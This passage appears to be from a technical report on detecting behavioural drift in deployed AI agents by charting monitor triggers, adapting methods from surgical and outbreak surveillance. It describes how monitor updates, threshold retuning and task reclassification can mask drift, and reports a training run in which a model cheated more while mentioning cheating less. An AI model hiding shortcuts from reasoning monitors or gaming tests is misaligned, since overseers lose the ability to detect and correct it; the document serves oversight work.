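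Steiner and colleagues compared adjusted and unadjusted charts for two sets of operations. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, and by March 1995 the unadjusted chart had signalled that they were better than their peers. The unadjusted chart for one experienced surgeon signalled worsening performance just before the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had been operating on easier cases and the experienced surgeon on harder ones.

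Nobody independently checked how well these surgeons operated, so the comparison shows only that differences between patients were large enough to explain both alarms. The team also resampled the first two years of data 1,000 times to test whether errors in the estimated risks could have changed the result. The conclusion about the trainees held even for extreme samples, but for the experienced surgeon, the path at the 95th percentile briefly crossed the alarm limit in mid-1995.

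With a threshold of 4.5, the chart averages one false alarm per 9,600 patients, or about one every nine years at this centre. It detects a doubling of the odds of death after an average of 215 patients, or about 11 weeks of operations. A chart that adds up observed minus expected deaths takes 485 patients at the same false-alarm rate. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, reached the same conclusion in simulations of a popular hospital display that plots the running difference between expected and observed deaths. The display is easy to read, but they recommend running a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart in the background to decide when something has changed.

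*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared a related method with official findings on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. Over 83 hospital-years, the method raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five cases of high mortality at two hospitals. The totals are close, but both methods used deaths after the same kind of operation, so their agreement does not prove that care at those hospitals was poor.

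### How much depends on the expected count

An adjusted chart is only as reliable as its expected count, as two British medical scandals show. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) re-examines deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol and deaths among the older patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 people. The test it uses adds up the same kind of score as a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart. In Bristol, the test could have given an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published, because the register supplied figures for comparison. For Shipman, the alarm came in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. These choices moved the alarm by 12 years, far more than switching to a different chart would.

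Even the earlier date makes the method look more useful than it would have been. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, point out that nobody had the necessary data on family doctors' death rates at the time. An alarm at the end of 1985 would also have come after about 64 of the killings.

They also describe a trial of risk-adjusted CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors, using records from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their alarms. The records contained little about patients' health, and annual death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for age. The researchers treated this unmeasured variation as overdispersion, which raised the death rate needed to trigger an alarm.

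England has run a live system of this kind since 2007. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, it uses hospital records to predict each patient's risk of death and keeps a separate CUSUM chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts. Each chart's threshold allows a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. If every trust had all 122 charts, chance alone would produce about 16 alerts a year. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts in nine and a half years, or about 90 a year. If the model of chance variation was right, most of these alerts had some cause other than chance.

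Cecil and colleagues also looked at what investigators found when the national regulator followed up 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013.

| Hospital's explanation | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Problems in care | 33% |
| Problems in both care and record-keeping | 36% |
| Errors in coding the records only | 14% |
| Unusual mix of patients only | 2% |
| Nothing to improve | 11% |
| No review or no stated cause | 4% |

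Few hospitals blamed an unusual mix of patients, which suggests that the adjustment for patient mix was working. But coding errors contributed to half of the alerts. A hospital that fails to record patients' other illnesses makes them look healthier than they are, so the expected number of deaths is too low. The figure for problems in care is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the hospitals investigated themselves and there was no comparison with hospitals that had no alert. A typical review covered 24 patients, and a careful reader of 24 sets of notes might find something to improve at almost any hospital. In only 25% of cases, the hospital thought that failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes.

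The system was also slow for reasons unrelated to its charts. The median time between a chart crossing its threshold and a letter to the hospital was 15 weeks, and a review of case notes then typically took a year. An agent's operator similarly depends on records, because they can't calculate an expected count until that day's tasks have been classified.

### Seasons, weekdays and testing volume

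Public-health agencies rarely know each person's risk of infection, but they do know that influenza rises every winter and that laboratories report fewer cases at weekends. An agent's triggers may well follow a weekly pattern too. If they average 24 a day on weekdays and 10 a day at weekends, the overall average is 20, but a CUSUM with an allowance of 22.41 still climbs by about eight triggers every working week before falling at the weekend. That rise is nearly half of a threshold of 18, so false alarms become more common.

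The usual remedy in Europe is an algorithm from Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, describe the version that the UK Health Security Agency now runs every week. It fits a regression to the past five years of weekly counts:

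$$\ln\mu_t=\theta+\beta t+\delta_{j(t)}.$$

Here μₜ is the expected count in week *t*, β is a long-term trend and δ adjusts for the time of year, with the year divided into ten periods. The model allows the variance to exceed the mean, and it gives less weight to past weeks that look like outbreaks so that they don't inflate the baseline. The algorithm raises an alert when the current count exceeds a threshold that it should exceed by chance in only 0.5% of weeks.

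Seasonal baselines help when the data have a seasonal pattern. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* used seven and a half years of data from Ethiopia. Methods with short baselines caught most outbreaks but also mistook ordinary seasonal rises for outbreaks. A far larger share of alerts were correct with the seasonal versions of Farrington's method. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* used hospital data with small counts and no seasonal pattern. There, the Farrington algorithm found six of seven outbreaks but gave too many false alarms.

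*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 methods on 231,000 simulated series of weekly counts. The table gives a few of its results.

| Method | False alarms (share of weeks without an outbreak) | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% |
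| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% |
| CUSUM with expected counts from a regression | 44.2% | 84.4% |

CUSUM's poor results mostly reflect its settings. The comparison used a software package's default threshold, which was far too low for these series. Supplying better expected counts did not help, because the threshold stayed the same. The simulated outbreaks were also brief, which favours methods that assess each week separately. Bédubourg and Le Strat note that CUSUM may be more useful for gradual changes.

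A CUSUM chart with a properly chosen threshold can detect outbreaks sooner than other methods. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared methods that all gave a false alarm on about one day in 200. The negative binomial CUSUM chart with a 28-day baseline took an average of 8.5 days to detect an outbreak, while three widely used methods with short baselines took 18 to 55 days.

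Farrington's method can miss slow drift because its regression includes a long-term trend. If an agent's triggers climb steadily for a year, the model fits the climb and predicts more of it. Moving baselines have the same weakness. An operator who uses the method for an agent should keep the weekday and seasonal terms but estimate them from a fixed period and leave out the trend.

During the pandemic, Simms and colleagues adapted the algorithm to give daily alerts for 316 local areas in England, with a 42-day baseline and an adjustment for the day of the week. At first they also adjusted for the number of tests, so the model effectively tracked the share of tests that were positive. This caused another problem when schools began testing pupils without symptoms in March 2021. Testing surged and the positive share fell. When testing dropped back about a week later, the share rose again, and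 more areas were rated red although infections had not surged. The team fixed this by removing the number of tests from the model.

The same thing can happen with sessions. Suppose an agent raises 20 triggers a day in 2,000 sessions, a rate of 1%. A customer then schedules 1,000 trivial jobs a day that never raise a trigger, and the rate falls to 0.67%. If the operator re-estimates the baseline and the customer later cancels the jobs, the rate rises by half, even though the number of triggers hasn't changed. Dividing by the total number of sessions works only while the mix of sessions stays the same. Calculating the expected number of triggers from the number of sessions of each task type avoids the error, because the trivial jobs add nothing to the expected number.

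Errors in the expected count also matter more for large streams. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* found that, across 959 diseases, false-positive rates rose substantially with the baseline count. This is probably because chance variation is proportionally smaller in large counts, so model errors are more noticeable. A fleet with 4,000 triggers a day has a daily standard deviation of about 63, or 1.6%, so if its expected count is 2% too low, the average day will look more than one standard deviation high.

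### How agent workloads have changed

The mix of work given to coding agents has changed at least as much as in the opening example. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model assigned each transcript to one kind of work.

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
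| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software (deploying, configuring, monitoring) | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |

The study does not report trigger rates, but such a shift could affect them, because deploying software gives an agent more opportunity to do damage than writing a document does. If 3% of sessions operating software raised a trigger, compared with 0.67% of other sessions, an increase in operating software from 14% to 21% of sessions would take the running example from 20 triggers a day to about 23. The rise would be spread over half a year, so its shape would not distinguish it from behavioural drift.

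The tasks also changed within each kind of work. Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. For fixing code it rose by about 32%, so the code-fixing tasks in April were probably more demanding than those in October. These estimates are rough, but Anthropic intended them for comparisons over time like this one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was roughly stable. The change therefore affected only the very longest runs, which are the most likely to set off a per-action monitor.

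Some changes in workload came from the users. New users let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which would have added many beginners at once. Anthropic also suspects that people gave the agent hobby projects over the holidays and more tightly defined work afterwards. Farrington's method would learn such a holiday pattern from five years of data, but few operators will have comparable records for an agent going back that far.

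Product decisions can change the workload suddenly. In 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans to a mode that lets the agent work for longer without stopping, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced. An operator who logs the dates of such changes has a possible explanation to check when a chart alarms a week later.

### Where the adjustment breaks down

A new type of task has no baseline rate. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily sessions switch to work the agent has never done before, with a true trigger rate of 4%. If the operator assumes the usual 1%, the expected count stays at 20 while the real average rises to 23. The adjusted score then averages +0.13 a day, and the chart will alarm within weeks. It is safer to leave the new work out of the main chart until it has its own baseline. Ten days would produce about 40 triggers, enough to estimate the rate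 with a relative standard error of 16%. But any drift during those ten days becomes part of the baseline.

Dividing the work into many types causes a milder form of the same problem. The running example has 1,800 triggers in 90 days of data. The standard error of each type's rate is 3% or 4% if these are split between two types, but about 15% if they are split evenly among 40. These errors largely cancel while the mix of types stays as it was in the baseline period, but not when the mix shifts, which is when the adjustment is needed. A regression on a few features of the task, like the one Steiner and colleagues fitted to the Parsonnet score, needs less data than a separate rate for every type.

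Even modest misclassification of tasks can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the classifier puts 10% of routine tasks in the riskier group and 10% of riskier tasks in the routine group. The two groups then look more alike than they are, with baseline trigger rates of 0.57% and 2.23% instead of 0.5% and 3%. When the true mix moves from 80/20 to 70/30, the expected count rises only to 22.7 while the actual average rises to 25, so the adjustment removes just over half of the false signal. The average score is still slightly negative, at −0.09, but with a threshold of 18 triggers the chart would give a false alarm about once a month instead of once a year.

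When Anthropic checked its task classifier, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. That is encouraging for a broad category, but a category such as "deploying to a live system" is harder to verify and matters more for triggers. Updating the classifier may also shift the expected count even though neither the agent nor its work has changed, so the operator should reclassify the baseline sessions with the new version.

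The most difficult case is when work gets harder within the same category, because the labels stay the same. A user who has seen an agent fix fifty small bugs may hand it a large one, and both are labelled "fixing code". Triggers can therefore rise because the agent has done well and is trusted with harder work. Steiner and colleagues found a similar pattern in surgery, where the more experienced surgeons typically received the riskier patients. Treating the extra variation as overdispersion, as the researchers did for family doctors, is a poor remedy here. It suits differences that come and go or vary between doctors, but difficulty that increases month after month still looks like drift, and wider limits only delay the alarm. Better measures of difficulty would help, as would giving the agent a fixed set of test tasks, whose difficulty cannot change.

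### Adjusting only for what comes before the agent acts

The operator also has to decide which facts about a session may be used to calculate the expected count. In a variation on the opening example, the two groups are sessions in which the agent uses administrator access, which trigger at 3%, and sessions in which it does not, which trigger at 0.5%. Users keep asking for the same things, but the agent's use of administrator access gradually rises from 20% of sessions to 30%, and triggers rise from 20 a day to 25.

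That is behavioural drift, but if the operator sorts sessions by the access the agent used, the expected count also rises to 25, the adjusted score averages −0.67 and the chart never alarms. The arithmetic is the same as when users supplied riskier tasks, so the operator cannot tell from the scores whether the users or the agent caused the change.

The expected count should therefore depend only on what is settled before the agent acts. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* likewise defines risk adjustment as adjustment for the patient's characteristics before surgery. A hospital can adjust for a patient's age, but if it adjusted for blood loss during the operation, it would excuse a surgeon who had become careless. For an agent, the expected count can depend on the user's request, the permissions the user granted and the system the agent is working on, but not on the tools the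 agent chose, the files it opened or the number of times it retried.

Sessions can grow longer because the workload has changed or because the agent has. If users ask for bigger jobs and sessions become 25% longer, a monitor that checks every action will raise more false triggers even if the agent is unchanged. Dividing triggers by the number of actions would correct for this, but it could also hide a change in an agent that had begun to take 25% more actions on the same job, for example by repeatedly trying to get round a blocked command. Adjusting instead for the job's size, estimated from the request alone, avoids this problem, though the estimate will be less accurate than the actual length.

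Anthropic's usage studies classify sessions from the whole transcript. This is reasonable for describing how people use an agent, but it can distort risk adjustment because the transcript includes the agent's decisions. If a user asks for help with a failing website and the agent decides to redeploy it, a classifier may label the session as operating software, which raises the expected count because of what the agent did. The user's later messages can also result from the agent's behaviour, since an agent that breaks something will soon be asked to repair it. Classifying from the opening request avoids these effects but misses real changes of task in long sessions.

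The operations by trainee surgeons show how easily a case's outcome can affect the category it is counted in. When a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. This made the trainees' results look better than they should have and the senior surgeons' results look worse. An agent that hands difficult sessions to another agent creates the same distortion unless the operator counts each session under the agent that started it.

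Steiner and colleagues also warn about judgements that an interested party can influence. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, partly because a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. Similarly, if a classifier estimates risk from a task summary that the agent writes, a change in how the agent writes summaries could raise the expected count.

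Adjusting a chart for a legitimate factor can hide a change that the operator wants to know about. Researchers tested a CUSUM chart on software that looks for signs of cancer in mammograms. They removed noise from the images from a chosen day onwards and charted the software's specificity, the share of healthy cases it left unflagged. With suitable settings, the chart detected fairly small changes quickly and gave few false alarms. Only the images had changed, not the software. A chart adjusted for image noise could have failed to signal the change, which would be appropriate if the operator only wanted to know whether the software had changed, but not if they were responsible for the patients.

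For this reason an operator should keep an unadjusted chart beside the adjusted one. If only the unadjusted chart alarms, the likely cause is riskier work or more of it, and the operator may want to restrict what users can delegate. If only the adjusted chart alarms, easier work may have been hiding worse behaviour. If both alarm, the workload is a less likely explanation, but the monitor may have changed rather than the agent.

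## Changes to the monitor: evidence from studies of measurement error

Risk adjustment corrects the expected count for the day's tasks, but it assumes the monitor stays the same. In the running example, a rise in the monitor's false-positive rate from 0.6% to 0.8% lifts the trigger rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, which is 24 triggers a day. A rise in the breach rate from 0.5% to 0.75% has the same effect. The tasks are identical in both cases, so the two changes look the same even on a risk-adjusted chart.

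A change of 0.2 percentage points is easy to overlook. If an operator ran both versions of the monitor on 500 harmless sessions, the old one would flag about three and the new one about four.

### How far error rates move

Changing a monitor's prompt or its underlying model can move its error rates by far more than 0.2 points. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was harmless and the other contained misbehaviour, such as insecure code, an answer skewed to fit a misleading hint, or an attempt to game a test. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms.

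The team also compared three prompts on several of the models. One asked only for a verdict, one also required quoted evidence, and one added a few labelled examples.

| Model | Missed: verdict only | Missed: evidence | Missed: examples | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: evidence | False alarms: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 18% | 32% | 50% | 48% |
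| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 22% | 41% | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 7% | 11% | 36% | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 30% | 39% | 36% | 29% |

Asking for evidence raised the false-alarm rate of three models by 12 to 22 points and slightly lowered that of the fourth. The rate rose in the three models even though the prompt told them to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Adding examples halved GPT-4o-mini's misses but increased DeepSeek-V3's. An operator therefore cannot assume that a prompt change will affect a new model the way it affected the old one.

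The rates in the table do not carry over to ordinary traffic. Half of the benchmark's responses contain misbehaviour, many of the harmless ones answer requests designed to provoke it, and the four models are inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 32% would flag about 640 harmless sessions a day in the running example, and no operator would keep it. The proportional changes are more informative. If a new prompt raised the example's false-positive rate in the same proportion as the evidence prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's, the rate would go from 0.6% to 0.94%, and the number of sessions flagged each day would go from 20 to about 27, even with no change in sensitivity.

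Figures from the ride-hailing company Uber are closer to live use. Its monitor checks users' requests to its agents and the agents' replies, but not the actions in between. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) compared several models on the same random sample of legitimate queries. The model Uber deployed approved 99% of them and a close relative approved 96%, so replacing the first with the second would raise false blocks from about 1% to about 4%. Changing the rules can matter as much as changing the model. On Uber's benchmark, adding a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones cut the share of violations that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%.

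Small tests cannot reliably measure how a change to the monitor affects its error rates. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran a language-model judge on 72 recorded agent runs, 38 of which contained a violation. When the judge assessed each step in isolation, it detected 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When it could also read the three most recent actions, it detected 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%, a difference of only two violations and three safe runs. The 95% interval for the 38.2% false-positive rate runs from 24% to 55%. Some of the judge's apparent errors may also be errors in the labels, which came mostly from rules about the tools and files involved. The labels did not account for, for example, whether the agent had removed private data from an email.

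### Changes nobody intended

Many monitors call a judge model through a provider's API. If the operator's code requests the model by a general name instead of a dated version, the provider's next update replaces the judge. The prompt, rules and threshold in the operator's records stay the same, so a jump in the trigger count looks like a change in the agent.

User feedback can change a monitor gradually, and gradual change is even easier to mistake for behavioural drift. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a plugin for coding agents that compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. If the prompt resembles a bad habit, the plugin warns the agent. Users can mark each warning as right or wrong. When the plugin retrains, it multiplies a description's weight by 0.7 for each of its warnings marked wrong and by 1.1 for each marked right.

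With these factors, a description keeps its weight only if about 79% of its warnings are right. A rule with only 40% of its triggers correct, as in the running example, would lose nearly 60% of its weight with every five labelled triggers, even if it was catching most of the real breaches. Wang's plugin accepts new weights only if they separate good prompts from bad ones better on a test set. But its measure of separation depends only on how the prompts rank against one another, so new weights can pass this test and still change the number of prompts past a fixed threshold.

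Retuning the monitor's threshold can remove all sign of drift from the trigger count. If software adjusts the threshold so that reviewers always receive about 20 triggers a day, the count stays near 20 whatever the agent does. The drift would show up only in the threshold, so the operator would have to chart that instead.

Even an improvement to the monitor can hide worse behaviour. Wang's plugin had been treating automatic system messages as user prompts, and Wang estimates that filtering them out removed 80% of false alerts. The same reduction in the running example would cut false triggers from 12 a day to between two and three, and the total from 20 to about ten. If the operator kept the old baseline, breaches could more than double before the total returned to 20.

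A monitor can also become less sensitive because the agent has changed. This is a particular risk for monitors that read the agent's written reasoning, since an agent can take a shortcut without writing about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

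If the monitor in the running example can catch a breach only when the agent's reasoning mentions it, a shift of this size would reduce its sensitivity from 80% to 57%. If breaches also increased by 26%, the number of triggers would fall from 20 to 19 a day, even though the agent had become worse.

Google's run was small and did not contribute to any production model. A deployed model also keeps the same weights until its developer replaces it, so a loss of this kind would probably arrive with a new version of the agent. But the loss in Google's run may be part of a wider trend. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

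### Correcting the trigger rate

If the monitor's error rates are known, the operator can calculate the breach rate from the trigger rate. For a single type of task, the trigger-rate identity is

$$r=bs+(1-b)f=f+b(s-f).$$

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *s* − *f* gives

$$b=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the running example it gives (0.997% − 0.6%)/(80% − 0.6%), or 0.5%, as it should.

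The estimate is fragile because its numerator is the difference between two similar numbers. If the operator believes the false-positive rate is 0.7% when it is really 0.6%, the estimated breach rate falls from 0.5% to 0.37%. If the operator believes it is 0.5%, the estimate rises to 0.63%. An error of 0.1 percentage points moves the result by about a quarter. Errors in sensitivity matter less, since assuming 70% instead of 80% raises the estimate by 14%.

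The formula does not protect against a monitor change that the operator has not noticed. If the false-positive rate rises to 0.8% and the operator still uses 0.6%, the formula gives a false breach rate of 0.75%, which is the error it was meant to prevent.

Measuring the false-positive rate accurately takes a large sample. If the monitor flags six of 1,000 harmless sessions, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.2% to 1.3%, and the breach rate could be from zero to about 1%. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the operator needs about 23,000 labelled harmless sessions if the true rate is 0.6%, and about 32,000 if it is 0.85%. At five minutes a session, labelling 32,000 would take one person more than a year full-time. Anthropic's test of its classifier on 10,000 real actions, one of the larger published tests, has a margin of error of about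 0.12 percentage points.

The operator can get the same precision on live traffic with much less reviewing. Since 99.5% of sessions are harmless, the operator already knows the number of harmless sessions almost exactly and only has to count the false triggers. For twelve days of traffic, that means reviewing about 240 triggers instead of about 24,000 sessions. This does not help with sensitivity, because the breaches that the monitor missed are among the other 23,760 sessions.

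### Comparing versions of the monitor

When the operator plans to update the monitor, the most direct check is to score the same stored sessions with the old and new versions. Because the sessions are identical, neither the agent nor its workload can explain any difference in scores.

Running both versions of the monitor on the same stored traffic also gives a more precise comparison. Suppose that over ten days of traffic, the old version flags 200 sessions and the new one flags 250, including 180 that the old version also flagged. The new version adds 70 flags and drops 20, so the difference of 50 has a standard error of √90, or about 9.5. If the old version's flags from the ten days before an update were instead compared with the new version's flags from the ten days after, the standard error would be about 21, and any change in the agent or its work would also affect the difference.

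The operator can multiply the old baseline of 20 by 1.25 and continue charting. This adds a standard error of about one trigger a day, similar to the error of a baseline estimated from 30 days of counts. Because a language model may judge the same session differently from one run to the next, the operator should also run the old version twice to see how many flags change by chance.

Uber makes a similar comparison on live traffic by first running a new version of its rules in "shadow mode", where it scores a sample of sessions without affecting users. The team then examines the cases where the new and active versions disagree. Pal and colleagues warn that the rate of disagreement is not an error rate, because either version may be wrong. Independent review settles the disputed cases and checks a sample of those where a stronger judge model and the monitor agree.

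Scoring sessions in parallel with the old and new monitors cannot reveal breaches that both miss. Last month's sessions also provide little information about a kind of breach that the agent began committing this week. The operator needs access to the old monitor, which may be unavailable after an unannounced update by the provider, and complete records, which can conflict with privacy. Uber, for example, keeps only a sample of content for debugging, limits or redacts it, and deletes it after a set period.

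**A frozen reference monitor** avoids repeated comparisons. The operator keeps one version of the model, prompt, rules and threshold unchanged and uses it only for charting, while a newer monitor protects users. If the newer monitor's count rises and the frozen one's does not, the update probably caused the rise. The frozen monitor needs a model that the provider cannot change or withdraw, such as one with open weights running on the operator's own servers.

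A frozen monitor's error rates can still change when the agent's behaviour changes. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with the simplest prompt missed 18% of specification gaming but 49% of safety and permission violations. If an agent shifted from the first kind of breach to the second, the sensitivity of this unchanged monitor would fall from 82% to 51%. A frozen monitor would also still miss shortcuts that an agent had stopped writing about, and it might wrongly flag tools created after the operator froze it.

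**Starting a new baseline with each version** is simpler. Uber records the version of the rules with every decision, so it can separate its counts by version. But if each baseline takes 30 days and the monitor changes every month, the operator can never start the chart. Restarting also hides slow drift. Suppose breaches start at 10 a day and increase by 5% a month, and the operator sets a new baseline every month. The first month's increase adds only 0.4 triggers a day, which the next baseline includes. After a year, there are 18 breaches a day, but no baseline has appeared out of date.

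Parallel scoring can link successive baselines and preserve the long-term trend, but errors accumulate. If each link has an independent error of 4%, twelve links have a combined error of about 14%.

Releasing the agent and the monitor on different dates makes a sudden jump easier to attribute. The gap should be longer than the detection delay. For a jump from 20 to 25, which takes seven or eight days to detect on average, three or four weeks would be reasonable. An operator who uses the same model for both must pin each version separately, or one update will change both. Separate dates do not help with gradual changes or updates the operator does not know about.

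### Charting confirmed triggers

Charting only the triggers that human reviewers confirm as real breaches removes the false ones. The next table shows the expected daily counts if reviewers check every trigger and make no mistakes.

| What happens | Triggers | Confirmed | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.8% | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| Breach rate rises to 0.75% | 24 | 12 | 50% |
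| Sensitivity falls to 40% | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Breach rate rises to 0.75% and sensitivity falls to 53% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The second and third rows have the same number of triggers but different numbers of confirmed ones, so a chart of confirmed triggers solves the problem that opened this section. By the delay law, with one false alarm a year, this chart detects the rise from 8 confirmed triggers to 12 in about seven days, plus review time, while a chart of all triggers takes 16 days to detect the rise from 20 to 24. If reviewers can check only a quarter of the triggers, the delay for confirmed triggers grows from seven days to about 27.

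The confirmed share is useful for diagnosis, but an operator should not chart it alone, because it falls both when false triggers increase and when the monitor starts missing more breaches.

Reviewers can change too. If they become stricter, or tire and confirm whatever the monitor flagged, the number of confirmed triggers changes even though the agent has not. An operator can check for this by slipping old triggers, whose verdicts are already settled, into the reviewers' queue without telling them. Uber takes a related precaution by withholding the monitor's decision from the judge model that labels its production samples.

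The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. Breaches have risen by half, but the number of triggers, the number confirmed and the confirmed share are the same as when nothing has changed. Reviewing triggers cannot reveal the increase, because the additional breaches are in sessions that the monitor did not flag.

### Combining automated and human labels

To find a fall in sensitivity, humans have to review some unflagged sessions. Prediction-powered monitoring combines a small number of human labels with automated labels for every session. Let *F* be 1 if the monitor flags a session and 0 if it does not, and let *Y* be 1 if a human reviewer finds a breach. With *N* sessions, of which humans review a random *n*, the estimated breach rate is

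$$\hat b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-F_j).$$

The first term is the trigger rate, and the second uses the reviewed sessions to estimate the breach rate minus the trigger rate. If the monitor begins to flag more harmless sessions, the first term rises and the second falls by the same amount on average. A fall in the monitor's sensitivity lowers the first term and raises the second, so these changes also cancel on average. The operator does not need to know either error rate, but the reviewed sessions must be a random sample from the same period.

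glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, applies the method to a simulated customer-service assistant. Every week, an automated judge labels 100 conversations for false statements and humans label 20 of them. The true error rate is 28%, the judge overstates it by ten points, and the operator wants an alarm if it exceeds 30%. Calculating a new confidence interval each week led to false alarms in four of 50 weeks. The library's monitor gave none, because it uses limits that remain valid under repeated checking, as betting methods do.

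In a second simulation, the true rate started climbing after week 15 and reached 63% by week 45. The library's monitor raised an alarm in week 38, when the rate was already about 55%. This was slow, especially since the settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. One reason is that the monitor tests the average since monitoring began, so the good early weeks offset the later ones. Each result comes from a single simulated run.

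Policy breaches are much rarer than the errors in that example, which makes the method less effective. Suppose reviewers in the running example can check 100 sessions a day for 30 days. The table shows the standard error of the estimated number of breaches a day when the true number is 10.

| How the operator uses the 100 reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sessions, human labels only | 2.6 |
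| Random sessions, combined with the monitor's labels by the formula above | 3.0 |
| The same, with the best weight on the monitor's labels | 2.2 |
| All 20 triggers and 80 random unflagged sessions | 1.4 |

The basic formula does worse than ignoring the monitor. The monitor makes about 14 mistakes a day (12 false triggers and two missed breaches), which is more than the number of breaches, so correcting its labels adds more noise than the labels remove. Reducing the weight on those labels helps somewhat. Reviewing every trigger and a sample of the other sessions works better, because the triggers contain most of the breaches. The operator then adds the confirmed triggers to an estimate of the missed breaches. In that estimate, each missed breach found in the sample counts as about 25.

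This design can detect the concealed drift in the last row of the earlier table. In a normal month, the 2,400 unflagged sessions that reviewers check should contain two or three breaches. If the breach rate rises to 0.75% and sensitivity falls to 53%, they should contain eight or nine. If nothing had changed, eight or more would occur in only about one month in 300. But reviewers have to recognise breaches without the help of a flag, and a month is a long time to wait for a result.

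Planting known breaches among the monitor's inputs is a quicker way to test its sensitivity. With 100 planted breaches, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 53% would be obvious within a day. But the test covers only the kinds of breach that someone thought to plant, and old recordings would not show that the current agent has stopped mentioning its shortcuts. The planted sessions should therefore include recent ones from the current version of the agent. If they all come from triggers that reviewers confirmed, the test will overstate the monitor's sensitivity, because the monitor has already caught every one.

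## Controlled experiments with AI agents

In a live deployment, nobody knows exactly when an agent began to drift, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm was late or false. In an experiment, researchers can introduce a change at a known time and see how the chart responds. Several researchers did this in 2026, charting agents' answers, errors or internal measurements, mostly within single runs. None charted policy triggers over weeks or months, so their results are more useful for deciding how to set up a trigger chart than for predicting how well it will work.

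### Fixed and moving baselines

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested control charts on agents that have to keep learning. Their system had five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent held some of the answers to 50 questions, 40 of which had fixed answers. The other ten were like questions about the weather or a share price, and their answers changed with a probability of 4% at each step. An agent could learn the current answer to a question outside its own share only by asking another agent. When agents kept their old answers, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

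The chart tracked a single number that summarised how the agents' answers at one step differed from their answers at other steps. One version of the chart used fixed limits calculated from steps 100 to 300. The number moved steadily away from its old average and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. The other version calculated its limits from the most recent 200 steps, and the number stayed mostly within them.

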